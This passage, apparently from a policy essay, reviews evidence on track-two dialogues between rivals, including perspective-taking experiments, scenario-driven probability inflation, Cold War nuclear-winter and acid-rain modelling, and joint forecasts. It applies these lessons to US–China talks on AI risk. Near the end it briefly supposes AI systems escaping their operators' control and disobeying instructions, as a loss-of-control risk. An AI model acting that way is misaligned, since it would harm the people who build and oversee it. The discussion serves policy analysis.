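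This difference between Americans and Chinese may not be permanent. The data are ten years old, and American opinion has changed since. According to the surveys that Abbe cites, the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. The share with a favourable view of China rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, though 71 per cent still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese respondents did in 2016, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

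*Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint from September 2025, however, reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries. Its main result is that support for escalation was lower after perspective-taking. Changes in how people saw the security dilemma explained little of this reduction, and nationalism predicted hawkish views much more consistently. The preprint weakens the case that perspective-taking backfires in China, but the peer-reviewed experiment deserves more weight for now. Neither study gives much reason to expect large benefits.

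In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tested other remedies through parallel survey experiments in both countries, run in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that theorists expect to calm a security dilemma: nuclear weapons, economic interdependence, the possibility of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones, and the fact that the dilemma is mutual. None of the prompts reduced the sense of threat much. The last result is particularly discouraging for organisers of dialogues, since many of them hope participants will take home a message close to "they are as afraid of us as we are of them". But participants who spend three days hearing that message from the people concerned may take it more seriously than survey respondents who read it in a sentence.

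### Competitive games and cooperative ones

Laboratory studies help explain why taking another person's perspective can calm some people and provoke others. Abbe describes an experiment in which students in Zhejiang, China, decided how much money to send to a partner. Students who took the partner's perspective sent more when the task was cooperative but less when it was competitive, because they expected an opponent to be less benevolent. In studies by Pierce and colleagues, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie to that competitor. The researchers call perspective-taking "a relational amplifier" because it strengthens whatever relationship people think they are in.

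This supports one of Jacquelyn Schneider's choices in the Brookings–Tsinghua games. She left it unclear which country had caused the accident, which made the task more cooperative, and perspective-taking should increase trust in a cooperative task. It also suggests that the good effects might not last in a real crisis, which would be competitive from the start.

The results of a simulated arms race are more hopeful, though mixed. Canadian participants negotiated over several rounds with an "enemy", each trying to maximise their own gains. Pairs in which both players tended to take the other's perspective earned more between them and reached more peaceful outcomes, but pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other person's feelings, reached fewer. If the same is true of governments, exercises between armed rivals may do better to aim for perspective-taking than for the empathy that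 Malhotra and Liyanage found in Sri Lanka. But the Canadian result is a correlation from a game in which nobody could get hurt, and it doesn't show whether training people in either skill would change how they play.

People may also try to take a rival's perspective and get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) measured how often this happens in an experiment with 839 Americans. Half rated how much climate change or illegal immigration threatened them with each of nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly give, and compared the guesses with random ones.

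Only guessers who thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance, although the others seemed to be trying. This belief explained accuracy better than political party or ideology did. Asking people to think first about the worried group's emotions, as many advocates of empathy recommend, made no significant difference.

If Landau-Wells's result applies to the dispute over artificial general intelligence, a Chinese expert who doubts that it is coming soon will tend to misjudge why his American colleagues fear it, however hard he tries. It would then make sense for an exercise to begin with technical demonstrations or test results that show the danger, and only then ask each side to explain the other's fears. This extrapolates from Americans guessing about other Americans, who had no reason to deceive one another. Guessing is presumably even harder between military rivals who speak different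 languages.

Joint exercises have an advantage over all these experiments because participants can ask the other side whether they have understood its view correctly. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking," which means looking for information that tests one's assumptions about the other side and changing one's beliefs to fit. If a Chinese participant says that the Americans withdrew their ships out of weakness, a retired American admiral can tell him that they did it to avoid a collision. He may not believe the admiral, but he will have learned that there is another explanation. None of the perspective-taking experiments in China and the United States included this step, so we can't infer much from their disappointing results about exercises that do.

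### How scenarios change probability estimates

Participants in an exercise think about the future as well as the rival, and thinking about the future has its own effects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political predictions for two decades, described one in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts broke a broad possibility into detailed scenarios, they judged the scenarios more likely in total than they had judged the possibility before.

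Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI error will start a clash between the United States and China in the next ten years. The facilitator then asks how the first such clash might begin. The participant gives 5 per cent to a drone that sinks a ship, 4 per cent to a false missile warning, 4 per cent to a cyber weapon that spreads too far, and 3 per cent to anything else. These options cover every case and don't overlap, so the figures should add up to 10 per cent, but they add up to 16.

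The new figure of 16 per cent could be closer to the truth, because the participant may have forgotten about cyber weapons when he gave his first answer. One way to check is to have him break down the peaceful futures too, which he had put at 90 per cent. Say he now gives 35 per cent to the governments agreeing on rules that prevent a clash, 25 per cent to both militaries keeping AI away from dangerous weapons, 30 per cent to accidents that commanders contain, and 20 per cent to peace for any other reason. That makes 110 per cent for peace and 126 per cent altogether. Since exactly one of these futures will happen, the total has to be 100. Scaling everything down in proportion brings the chance of a clash to about 13 per cent.

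When Tetlock had experts work through scenarios, including some about whether Canada would break up, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts who draw on many theories, whom he calls foxes and who were generally his better forecasters. Foxes are probably overrepresented at track-two meetings, since someone with a single fixed theory of China has less reason to go.

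Detail adds to the problem, because each step a designer adds to make a scenario more vivid also makes it less likely, while players may well feel that it has become more likely. A story with five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, sounds plausible throughout, but the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

Exercises on AI risk rarely explore in detail how things could go well. Organisers write scenarios in which something goes wrong, because participants have little need to practise for a year without incidents. Participants are therefore likely to leave with higher estimates of the danger, partly because they have learned about it and partly because it has become easier to imagine. Neither reason has much to do with whether the rival keeps its promises. If the group also discusses how a government might cheat on an AI agreement, cheating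 should seem more likely for the same reasons. Participants could then go home more afraid of the danger and less trusting of each other, even if everyone had behaved well.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a forum post, reports a small pilot that gives a rough idea of how a frightening scenario might affect estimates about AI cooperation. The participants were 42 people recruited from the LessWrong channel on Telegram. About half first read a scenario in which China is about to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI, and had to decide, as president, whether to launch an immediate strike. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of US–Chinese cooperation over the next hundred years.

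The people who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four. The estimate for an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons rose from 39 to 48 per cent, and the estimate for mutual inspections of AI laboratories rose from 23 to 28. But although the group thought cooperation more likely in the long run, 38 per cent of them, or about eight people, were prepared to start a war by authorising the strike. The sample is too small and unusual to prove anything. The survey also had no question about an unwelcome future such as war, so we can't tell whether the scenario made cooperation in particular seem more likely or pushed up every estimate.

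Larger surveys also suggest that worry about AI and support for international cooperation are separate attitudes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of several countries. People who considered AI riskier more strongly preferred regulation that favours safety over innovation. Support for international over national regulation was stronger among people who generally favour solving global problems together, even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

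A Chinese citizen who becomes more worried about AI might therefore ask Beijing for stricter rules at home without wanting a treaty with Washington. Even so, in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, 60 per cent of Americans and 61 per cent of Chinese favoured cooperating with the other country when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. That position could include both an AI agreement and an export ban, so it gives little guidance about what either public would accept.

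### The quality of dialogue evaluations

Evaluators of real dialogues report better results than the survey experiments suggest. Fisher and colleagues conclude from their review that most dialogues seem to change participants for the better, and that empathy and trust usually rise in dialogues meant to build relationships. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak and call some of it dubious. Many studies measured how participants' thinking changed, but few also measured feelings or behaviour. Researchers disagree about how long the changes last, and about whether participants who come to trust the people they meet also come to trust the group those people belong to.

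Whether trust in a counterpart extends to the rival's military is especially important for US–Chinese talks. An American may completely trust a Chinese scholar he has known for seven years, but that trust has little bearing on a crisis unless he also changes his mind about the officers who command the drones. An evaluator could ask him about the scholar and the officers separately, but a questionnaire with a single item on "trust in the other side" doesn't distinguish between them.

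Evaluators also know little about what causes the changes they find. Fisher and colleagues mention that trust increased after a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz, but say that very little is known about why. It could have been the facilitator, the meals or the problem they were discussing, so organisers don't know what to copy if they want to repeat the success. Some reviewers have also compared dialogue with other methods of reducing prejudice and found it slightly less effective. A better design for AI exercises would have to separate the effects of these elements, and measure participants' beliefs about the rival government as well as about the people who attend.

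### Whether experts react like everyone else

Most of the people in these studies were students or members of the public, and the Sri Lankan participants had lived through a civil war. Security experts might react differently because they know more, have thought about the other side for decades, and may have professional reasons not to change their minds.

Political scientists seem to overstate how differently political elites and ordinary citizens make decisions. Kertzer reached this conclusion in 2022 after comparing 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both groups. Elites do hold different political attitudes, but much of that gap comes from basic demographics and rather little from expertise. A study of members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, also found that experience had a limited role. Legislators differed in how credible they found a costly signal,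 and their foreign policy leanings mattered more than their military or political experience.

So the use of ordinary people is a poor reason to dismiss the perspective-taking experiment, since hawkish military officers may well respond as hawkish civilians do. However, the comparison covers brief treatments, such as a paragraph in a survey, so we can infer little from it about how experts respond to years of meetings. Organisers also choose who takes part. If perspective-taking hardens the views of people who already see the other side as a threat, as the Chinese results suggest, a dialogue that attracts the least suspicious experts in each country may go well, but we could not infer from it how their colleagues would react.

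To test whether invented details distort results, Brutger, Kertzer and several colleagues repeated well-known survey experiments with more or less realistic settings. They found no evidence that making a situation hypothetical changed the results much, though naming real countries mattered in some situations and adding detail made the effects smaller. This is mildly reassuring about games set in invented countries such as Green-Land and Blue-Land, but players may be less calm when the game is about Taiwan.

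Time pressure is a bigger concern. In forthcoming work, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They draw on four studies, including an experiment in which people had to decide quickly and an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials. A game with breaks and a long discussion afterwards gives people time to think carefully. Participants may sincerely conclude that they would hold fire, then behave differently in a real crisis with ten minutes to decide.

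Experts also rarely decide alone. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less in response to new information. Mixing people with different views may not help much. An earlier set of experiments found that diverse groups were about as prone to hawkish biases as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. An American who returns from an exercise less worried about Chinese intentions will usually report to a committee, and on this evidence the committee will be harder to persuade than he was.

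## Rivals who modelled and forecast the future together

A committee may be easier to persuade if the returning expert brings a calculation that its own specialists can check. During the Cold War, Soviet and American scientists made such calculations about the climate after a nuclear war and acid rain in Europe. Since 2013, policy institutes in rival countries have also written joint forecasts of world politics. These are probably the closest precedents for exploring the future of AI together, and we know how relations between the countries developed afterwards.

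### How burning cities could cool the planet

Before 1983, most official studies of nuclear war counted the people and buildings that the bombs would destroy directly. *The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2016), a history of scientific cooperation across the Iron Curtain, cites a 1976 American scenario in which 6,559 megatons fall on the United States and 80 to 90 per cent of the population survives. Planners who believed such figures could imagine winning a nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) complained that some policymakers dismissed talk of human extinction as alarmist.

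In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that soot from burning cities and forests would block out sunlight. Sagan and four colleagues then estimated the effect on the climate in a study known as TTAPS, after its authors' initials. The study grew out of research on how dust storms cool the surface of Mars.

In the main TTAPS scenario, the two sides explode 10,400 warheads with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, and about a fifth of that yield hits cities and industry. The resulting fires send 225 million tons of smoke into the air. The smoke absorbs sunlight, which warms the upper air and leaves the ground dark and cold. For more than a week, less than 5 per cent of sunlight reaches the ground in the northern middle latitudes. Temperatures fall by up to 30°C and stay below freezing for about three months. These figures come from the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984),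 a secret assessment that the agency released in 2010.

The weakest step in the calculation is estimating how much smoke the fires would produce. Nobody had measured this quantity, which depends on the weather, the fuel and the supply of oxygen, and the CIA's analysts thought it could vary by a factor of ten or more. The same war could therefore bring near-darkness or a haze. The share of direct sunlight that passes through a cloud is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke. A cloud with an optical depth of 3 lets through about 5 per cent of direct sunlight. With a tenth of the smoke, the optical depth is 0.3 and about 74 per cent gets through.

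The choice of targets also affects how much the climate cools. When the TTAPS scientists simulated a 3,000-megaton attack on military sites that spared the cities, the climate cooled less than in their main scenario. They found that an attack of only 100 megatons on cities still had large effects, although they used different assumptions about smoke there.

Vladimir Aleksandrov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computer Center in Moscow, led the parallel Soviet work. In 1978 he had spent eight months in the United States, mostly learning to run a model of the global atmosphere on a Cray-1 supercomputer in Colorado. His hosts ignored instructions never to let him near the computer. Back in Moscow, his group's computer needed about 40 hours to simulate one year. He estimated that a Cray could do the same job in eight minutes.

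Aleksandrov went to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, when the American group presented its results to other scientists. By August he and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had written their own report. They used a published scenario of about 5,700 megatons and a three-dimensional model that included the oceans, whereas TTAPS had used a simpler one. In their first results, temperatures fell by 15 to 40°C across a region from Chad to Novosibirsk.

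The two groups presented their findings that autumn at a conference in Washington, with a live television link to Moscow. The Americans showed their graphs on computer displays, and the Soviet scientists held up graphs they had drawn by hand. Sagan pressed Iurii Izrael, the head of the Soviet weather service, to share measurements from nuclear tests. Izrael evaded the question, although one of Rindzevičiūtė's interviewees says that he had such data.

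The organisers could now say that scientists from both superpowers had reached the same conclusion. Their agreement was weaker confirmation than it sounded, because the Soviet team had taken its climate model and its assumptions about smoke from Western work. If the Americans had overestimated the smoke, the Soviet team would have repeated their mistake. But the Soviet team did test whether severe cooling would still occur when winds and oceans moved heat around, which a simpler model couldn't do.

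About 300 scientists then took part in an international assessment. They met in Leningrad, Delhi and several other cities and published two volumes of results. They paid more attention to food, and concluded that a major nuclear war could put most of the world's population at risk of starvation.

Meanwhile, the temperature estimates became less extreme. Critics pointed out that rain might wash out much of the smoke within two weeks, and that a war in winter would cool the land less. Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist, proposed a milder "nuclear autumn". He also rejected a fixed threshold for disaster, because the effect would depend on the season and on how much of each city burned. By the early 2000s, researchers had turned mainly to regional wars, according to Ginzburg's *“Nuclear Winter” Hypothesis Research and Responsibilities in Nuclear Policy*.

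A milder effect could still be a disaster. The 1815 eruption of Tambora lowered the average global temperature by only about 1°C, yet crops failed across Europe and the United States the next year. The CIA thought nuclear war might seriously damage harvests in some areas even if the early estimates were ten times too high.

### Whether nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev

People think the idea of nuclear winter helped to slow the arms race mainly because of Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. In a documentary by Retro Report, the physicist Frank von Hippel says Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that it increased his concern about nuclear war. KAUST, the Saudi university where Stenchikov now works, goes further. Its notice *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) credits the joint research with helping to persuade both Gorbachev and Reagan that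 nobody can win a nuclear war.

A university's announcement of a professor's prize is weak evidence of what influenced two heads of state. Von Hippel is a better witness, partly because he doubted in the 1980s that the research had much effect on defence policy. But he is reporting a politician's later account of his own motives, and politicians have reason to say that science persuaded them.

The CIA predicted in December 1984 that nuclear winter research alone wouldn't change Soviet nuclear policy. Its analysts wrote that the Soviet work came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models" and served mainly to turn Western opinion against new American weapons. They also reported that Soviet scientists admitted in private to errors that made their results more severe, but repeated the official line in public.

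This assessment is fairly strong evidence about the scientists, because the analysts drew on reports from the international scientific community and had interviewed a defector who knew the field. It is much weaker evidence about Soviet leaders, because the analysts admitted they didn't know the leaders' private views. They also finished it three months before Gorbachev took power, so they couldn't have known how he would react.

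The research could have served as propaganda and still worried the people who ordered it. Soviet officials would probably have dismissed an American calculation as a trick to make them disarm, but their own Academy was telling them much the same thing. Evgenii Velikhov, the physicist who promoted the research, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and a former chief of the general staff. In 1986 the Party official Vadim Zagladin wrote that the scientists' conclusions had shaped the draft of a new Party programme. The programme warned that a world war would have no victors, though such programmes are partly propaganda too.

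Velikhov also had access to Gorbachev. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, he belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust", a group that wanted to end the arms race. This makes it more likely that Gorbachev heard about nuclear winter, but less clear that the theory changed his mind, because he may have welcomed it as support for what he already wanted to do.

The 1987 treaty between Gorbachev and Reagan doesn't settle whether fear of a nuclear winter drove arms cuts. It abolished an entire class of missiles but left both countries with thousands of long-range warheads. Sagan had suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, so a leader who feared one above all would have wanted much deeper cuts, but the treaty may have been all he could get.

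Historians disagree about the project's effect. Lawrence Badash, who wrote its first history, thought it had little influence on defence policy. Rindzevičiūtė replies that scholars have looked too narrowly at treaties. She argues that the research changed how Soviet thinkers understood government by showing them that nature limits what a state can control. Her evidence includes a leading Soviet philosophy journal, which began to discuss nuclear winter and the biosphere in September 1984. This is good evidence that Soviet intellectuals changed what they published, but weaker evidence of any change in military planning.

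Nuclear winter probably gave Gorbachev a respectable argument for a policy he already favoured, and may have made him favour it more. The argument didn't require him to trust Reagan. Under ordinary deterrence, a leader holds back because he expects the other side to retaliate. A leader who believes in nuclear winter has another reason to hold back, because he expects a large attack on cities to harm his own country even if the victim never fires back.

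### What the institute near Vienna changed

Aleksandrov's project depended on a loose network of scientists, but other Soviet and American researchers had a permanent place to work together. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed an "East–West institute" in 1966, and the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, took up the idea at a summit the following year. In 1972 the two countries and ten others founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which soon moved into a palace outside Vienna. Systems analysts use mathematical models to study how the parts of something complicated, such as an energy supply, affect one another. The institute's staff worked on energy, food, water, transport and the environment, under rules that excluded classified data.

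The founders had different motives. Soviet officials hoped for access to Western computers, which an export embargo kept from them. Americans, in Rindzevičiūtė's view, may have hoped that Western methods would gradually make Soviet government more liberal. She explains their cooperation with the psychologist Karl Weick's observation that people can work together without sharing values if they have similar goals and find each other predictable. The arrangement was also fairly robust, since the negotiators met again within months of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

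The institute's best-known joint product was RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that its scientists developed in the early 1980s. Wind carries sulphur from power stations and factories into other countries, where it falls with the rain on forests and lakes. The model covered emissions from 27 European countries. A user chose how a country would produce its energy and how strictly it would control pollution, and the model calculated the emissions, where they would land and how much damage they would do, up to 2030.

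The modellers divided Europe into squares 150 kilometres wide to calculate where sulphur came from. The Soviet government wouldn't say how much came from each of its squares, because the figures could have revealed the location of heavy industry that an enemy might bomb. It supplied national totals instead, and agreed to provide some data on pollution crossing its western border. This was enough to build a useful but less precise model.

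The team checked the figures that governments sent. If a country reported too little pollution for the size of its industry, the modellers calculated a more plausible figure and confronted its officials. They did this with Poland, Italy and Romania, and usually found that the cause was flawed methods rather than lies. One person admitted to Rindzevičiūtė that the modellers sometimes thought it polite not to investigate too closely.

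The RAINS modellers also had to win over the negotiators. When they first came to the Geneva talks, they had to stay in a lounge next to the meeting hall because some delegates objected to outsiders. In September 1984, they demonstrated RAINS to about 25 policymakers during a lunch break. The Soviet negotiators were sceptical at first but helped them get access to the talks. The following year, governments including the Soviet Union signed a protocol to reduce sulphur emissions.

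The RAINS model probably helped negotiators agree on the protocol, but some of them already wanted such a policy. Sweden, Norway and Finland had proposed a 30 per cent cut in June 1983, more than a year before the lunchtime demonstration. Leen Hordijk recalls that the chief Soviet, Canadian and Dutch negotiators came to see RAINS as the only way to reach agreement, but he led the project, so he is hardly a neutral judge.

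Rindzevičiūtė contrasts this work with the research on nuclear winter. Aleksandrov and his American colleagues had raised a frightening problem, but their models gave ministers no practical guidance. Hordijk's team offered governments help with a decision they already had to make, and was careful not to recommend a policy. It also had the backing of an established institute and worked closely with the officials in charge of the negotiations.

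The political scientist Robert Darst is more sceptical of Soviet participation, arguing that Moscow joined environmental agreements to improve its image abroad and that they had no effect on local environmental policy in the Soviet Union. Rindzevičiūtė thinks he overlooks how the work changed Soviet science and government. To build models with foreigners, Soviet scientists had to travel, share data and learn to admit uncertainty, and this made it easier for them to question their own government's plans.

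She gives an example from a Moscow institute that the Soviet Union created as IIASA's counterpart. In 1979, 1982 and 1984, its modellers told successive prime ministers that economic growth would fall sharply unless the state spent much more on research. They had to work around the state planning committee, which refused to give them economic data even though they could easily get CIA reports on the Soviet economy. But they were afraid to model a collapse of the Soviet Union, so their forecasts left out the scenario that most needed attention.

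The scientists at IIASA also avoided other subjects, including human rights. Their work did little to protect the institute from politics. The American government withdrew its funding in the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were at their worst in years and a joint institute would have been especially useful.

### Joint forecasts and what happened next

The policy institutes set out to explore how their own governments would behave, a harder subject than smoke or sulphur. In 2013 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published *China-US Cooperation: Key to the Global Future* with the China Institute of International Studies, which belongs to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The project took a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *A Vision for China-US Relations* (2013). The teams started from separate Chinese and American reports on global trends, and then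 working groups from both countries wrote a joint assessment. They also used projections from International Futures, a computer model of global development, according to the Korbel School's *Atlantic Council’s China-U.S. Working Group releases new report*.

The report described a future full of problems that neither country could solve alone. Both could prosper if they cooperated, but the problems could endanger everyone if they didn't. The Atlantic Council says the working group recommended a "Vision Group" of senior experts and former officials to build on Xi Jinping's proposal for a new type of great-power relationship.

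This recommendation required very little of either government. Its central phrase was also vague enough for both sides to sign without agreeing. An American could read it as a promise to work together on climate change, while a Chinese official could read it as a promise to respect China's territorial claims. Such ambiguity is harder to sustain in work on a physical model, because the modellers eventually have to enter specific numbers.

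Garrett and Fingar (2013), two American foreign-policy experts, defended cooperation on different grounds. They argued that countries should not have to build trust before working on common threats, because each would be protecting its own interests. This argument is sensible and may also apply to AI, but those shared interests didn't prevent relations from deteriorating. Five years after the report, the United States and China were in a trade war, and the United States later restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

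The Atlantic Council's next partner was IMEMO, a Moscow research institute that advises on world economics and politics. The two began their study before the 2014 crisis over Ukraine and finished it afterwards. The Atlantic Council's *Global System on the Brink* (2015), a condensed version of the study, looks twenty years ahead and aims to avoid a greater conflict and reach a "new normal of cooperation between Russia and the West." The full report, *Global System on the Brink* (2016), sets out four scenarios for a new world order and makes recommendations.

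The authors deserve credit for finishing the study when their governments were barely on speaking terms, but one of its leaders soon became gloomier. In 2016, Burrows wrote *Global Risks 2035*, an assessment, without a Russian partner. He judged that the increased risk of major conflict was the biggest change in the world since 2012. In the assessment's worst scenario, as the Atlantic Council later summarised it, China, Russia and their partners face the United States and its allies in a new Cold War, and war seems inevitable. In 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

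The EU–Russia Expert Network (EUREN) used the most explicit scenario method of the three. From February to September 2020, 40 experts from Russia and 14 EU countries worked with facilitators from a German company. They started with an online survey and a workshop, whose programme covered European security, the countries between Russia and the EU, and economic relations (EUREN, 2020). They then wrote four scenarios for 2030: "A Cold Partnership", "Community of Values", "Descending into Anarchy" and "On the Brink of War" (*The EUREN Report 2 on "Alternative futures of EU-Russia relations in 2030"*, a 2020 notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS).

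In the cold partnership scenario of Fisher and Timofeev's *EU-Russia in 2030*, Russia and the EU still disagree about security but cooperate widely on climate change, digital technology and visas. The experts thought such a pragmatic partnership could keep the peace, although they expected the fundamental disagreements to last through the decade. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Alternative Futures of EU-Russia Relations in 2030* notes that none of the four scenarios fully resolves the problems of European security. The EU's diplomats invited readers to weigh the costs and benefits of the relationship, a milder request than the Atlantic Council's proposal for a new group of experts.

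The network published its scenarios in November 2020, and Russia invaded Ukraine fifteen months later. One of the scenarios described the danger of war, but that isn't enough to judge whether they were right or wrong. If each expert had written down the probability of a major Russian war in Europe before 2030, we could score their answers. We could also see whether the Russian and European experts had differed, and whether their discussions had made their estimates more accurate or only more similar.

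None of this shows that the forecasts did harm, or that they did nothing to help relations. A report by a few dozen experts could hardly have stopped an invasion that a president had decided on. Experts still found uses for the method after the war began. The European Leadership Network's *Scenario-building workshop* (2024) describes a meeting in Istanbul in October 2023, where Russian, Ukrainian and other European experts discussed how the war might end. The organisers wrote the possible outcomes in advance and asked the participants what each would mean for Europe. Choosing the outcomes beforehand was probably wise, since Russians and Ukrainians might never have agreed on which to include.

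### Physical models, political stories and AI

The scientists seem to have influenced governments more than the policy institutes did, but they also had advantages unrelated to physics. Hordijk's team worked for years alongside officials who needed an agreement, while the institutes spent about a year writing for no specific audience. A fairer test would compare models of different subjects by similar people under the same government, and Soviet censorship comes close to providing one. The censors let scientists publish forecasts in which nuclear winter killed every Soviet citizen, but refused to let modellers publish a forecast in which Soviet economic growth slowed from about 5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

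The censors were presumably less worried about forecasts of extinction because the Communist Party could be blamed for a slowing economy but not for how soot behaves. Acid rain was an intermediate case, because the chemistry was neutral but the model showed which countries were polluting their neighbours' lakes. Some British scientists denied that Britain had contributed to the damage in Scandinavia, and Soviet scientists found it easier to cooperate with Westerners on nuclear winter than on acid rain. A physical model therefore persuades people more easily when it doesn't show who is to blame.

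It also helps if the danger doesn't depend on the rival's intentions. A Soviet general who thought all Americans were liars could still worry about smoke from the fires his own missiles would start, and he could ask his own scientists to rerun the model with a different amount of smoke. A European general had no similar way to check the EU–Russia scenarios, because whether 2030 brought a cold partnership or a war depended mostly on what Russia's leaders would choose. A Russian expert's assurance about those choices was only as reliable as the expert's knowledge of the Kremlin.

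AI risk resembles both kinds of case because it includes several different dangers. Loss of control is most like nuclear winter. An AI system that escaped its operators could harm the country that built it, so a government has reason to be careful with its own systems even if it expects the worst of its rival. Nobody has seen the full catastrophe, so experts have to infer it from models and smaller failures.

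The comparison with AI has limits. Physicists on both sides of the Cold War agreed on how smoke absorbs light and disagreed mainly about how much smoke there would be. Specialists have no comparable equation to predict whether an advanced AI system will turn against its operators, and the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue couldn't agree on whether artificial general intelligence was coming at all. A joint model of loss of control over AI would have to assume answers to the questions they disagree about most.

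AI researchers have one large advantage over the nuclear winter scientists, who couldn't test their predictions by burning a hundred cities and measuring the smoke. They can run the same test on many AI systems and see how often each disobeys an instruction. If Chinese and American laboratories did this separately, on systems they had built themselves, agreement between their results would be much better evidence than a Soviet calculation made with a borrowed American model. But if one side needed the other's hardware to take part, the work would raise the same complaint about access to technology as nuclear winter research, which the CIA noted gave Soviet scientists continued access to American computers. Washington is at least as protective of AI chips today as it was of those computers.

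Terrorist misuse of AI is more like acid rain, at least when the weapon is a pathogen. Diseases cross borders, epidemiologists in both countries use similar equations, and each government can estimate its own losses. But the most useful data may be secret, as Soviet emissions data were, and the two sides might have to share only totals that don't reveal where a laboratory is or what it can do.

Racing and accidental escalation look much more like the subjects of the joint political forecasts. Experts can model an AI race, and they may learn something by arguing about the model's assumptions. But the most important input is how each government will respond to the other, and either government can change its response after the experts finish their work.

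## How ideas from unofficial meetings reach governments

After a joint futures exercise, experts still have to get their conclusions to someone who can act on them. The acid rain modellers did this by showing their model to negotiators over lunch. Most participants in unofficial meetings never get such direct access to negotiators. They return to a university or an institute and have to pass on what they learned through people they know.

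Kaye found that the dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia changed their participants more than they changed policy. A fair number of officers, diplomats and scholars came to think differently about security. Some of their ideas spread through colleagues, newspapers and parliaments and began to affect policy, but there was no dramatic shift in either region.

In the Middle East, specialists learned a great deal, but policy did not change. Israel and a group of Arab states opened official talks on arms control in 1992, and unofficial meetings began alongside them. By 1995, Egyptian and Israeli specialists understood each other's positions well, but Egypt still wanted to discuss Israel's nuclear weapons and Israel still refused. The official talks stopped that year and never resumed, though the unofficial ones continued.

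South Asia is a more ambiguous case. Indian and Pakistani experts had been meeting in the Neemrana dialogue since 1991, but both governments tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In 2005 they agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, which is the kind of measure such experts recommend. But the governments had already agreed in 1991 to give notice of large military exercises, so officials probably did not need the dialogue to think of it.

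### Posts, friendships and permission

During the Cold War, scientists who also advised their governments were the best at bringing ideas from unofficial meetings to officials. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was a leading figure in the Pugwash conferences. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a 1972 memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers. According to the memorandum, Pugwash mattered because its participants knew the problems well and "can unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems".

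Several Americans were in a similar position. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Franklin Long sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that Wiesner attended when President Johnson discussed missile defence with his defence secretary and the military chiefs. So the Americans whom Soviet scientists met at conferences could speak to a president, although generals could too.

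Friendships kept the contacts going. At a Pugwash conference in Sochi, a Time reporter watched Millionshchikov lunge after a Frisbee thrown by Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Russia. People who like each other also write letters, and Millionshchikov arranged an important meeting in Moscow by letter in October 1967.

Governments decide who may travel to unofficial meetings and which advice to take from them. Millionshchikov had wanted to hold that meeting a year earlier but couldn't get clearance, and he blamed the war in Vietnam, according to an unevaluated American report in the National Security Archive (1967). Existing policy is also an obstacle to new ideas. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the Soviet participants in Moscow that governments usually find it easier to continue a policy than to change it. He added that an outside voice could sometimes sway the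 decision when a president's advisers disagreed.

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that the Soviet Union's secrecy and the limited access to its leaders could work in favour of outside scientists. They had very few ways to put an idea to a leader, but once they had persuaded one, few people could block it. In the United States, scientists could promote an idea through Congress, the press and several agencies, but its opponents could use all of these routes too.

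A project to monitor nuclear tests illustrates the Soviet half of this argument. In early 1986 Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted private scientists to set up seismic stations in the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet foreign ministry found the idea unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up, but a colleague suggested trying the Academy of Sciences instead. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel recalls joining a delegation in April that exchanged polite statements with the foreign minister over tea and cookies. He then went to see Evgenii Velikhov, the physicist with access to Gorbachev, who began by asking whether the visitors had any good ideas. They organised a workshop in Moscow for the following month. Less than two months after the workshop, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres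 from the Soviet test site.

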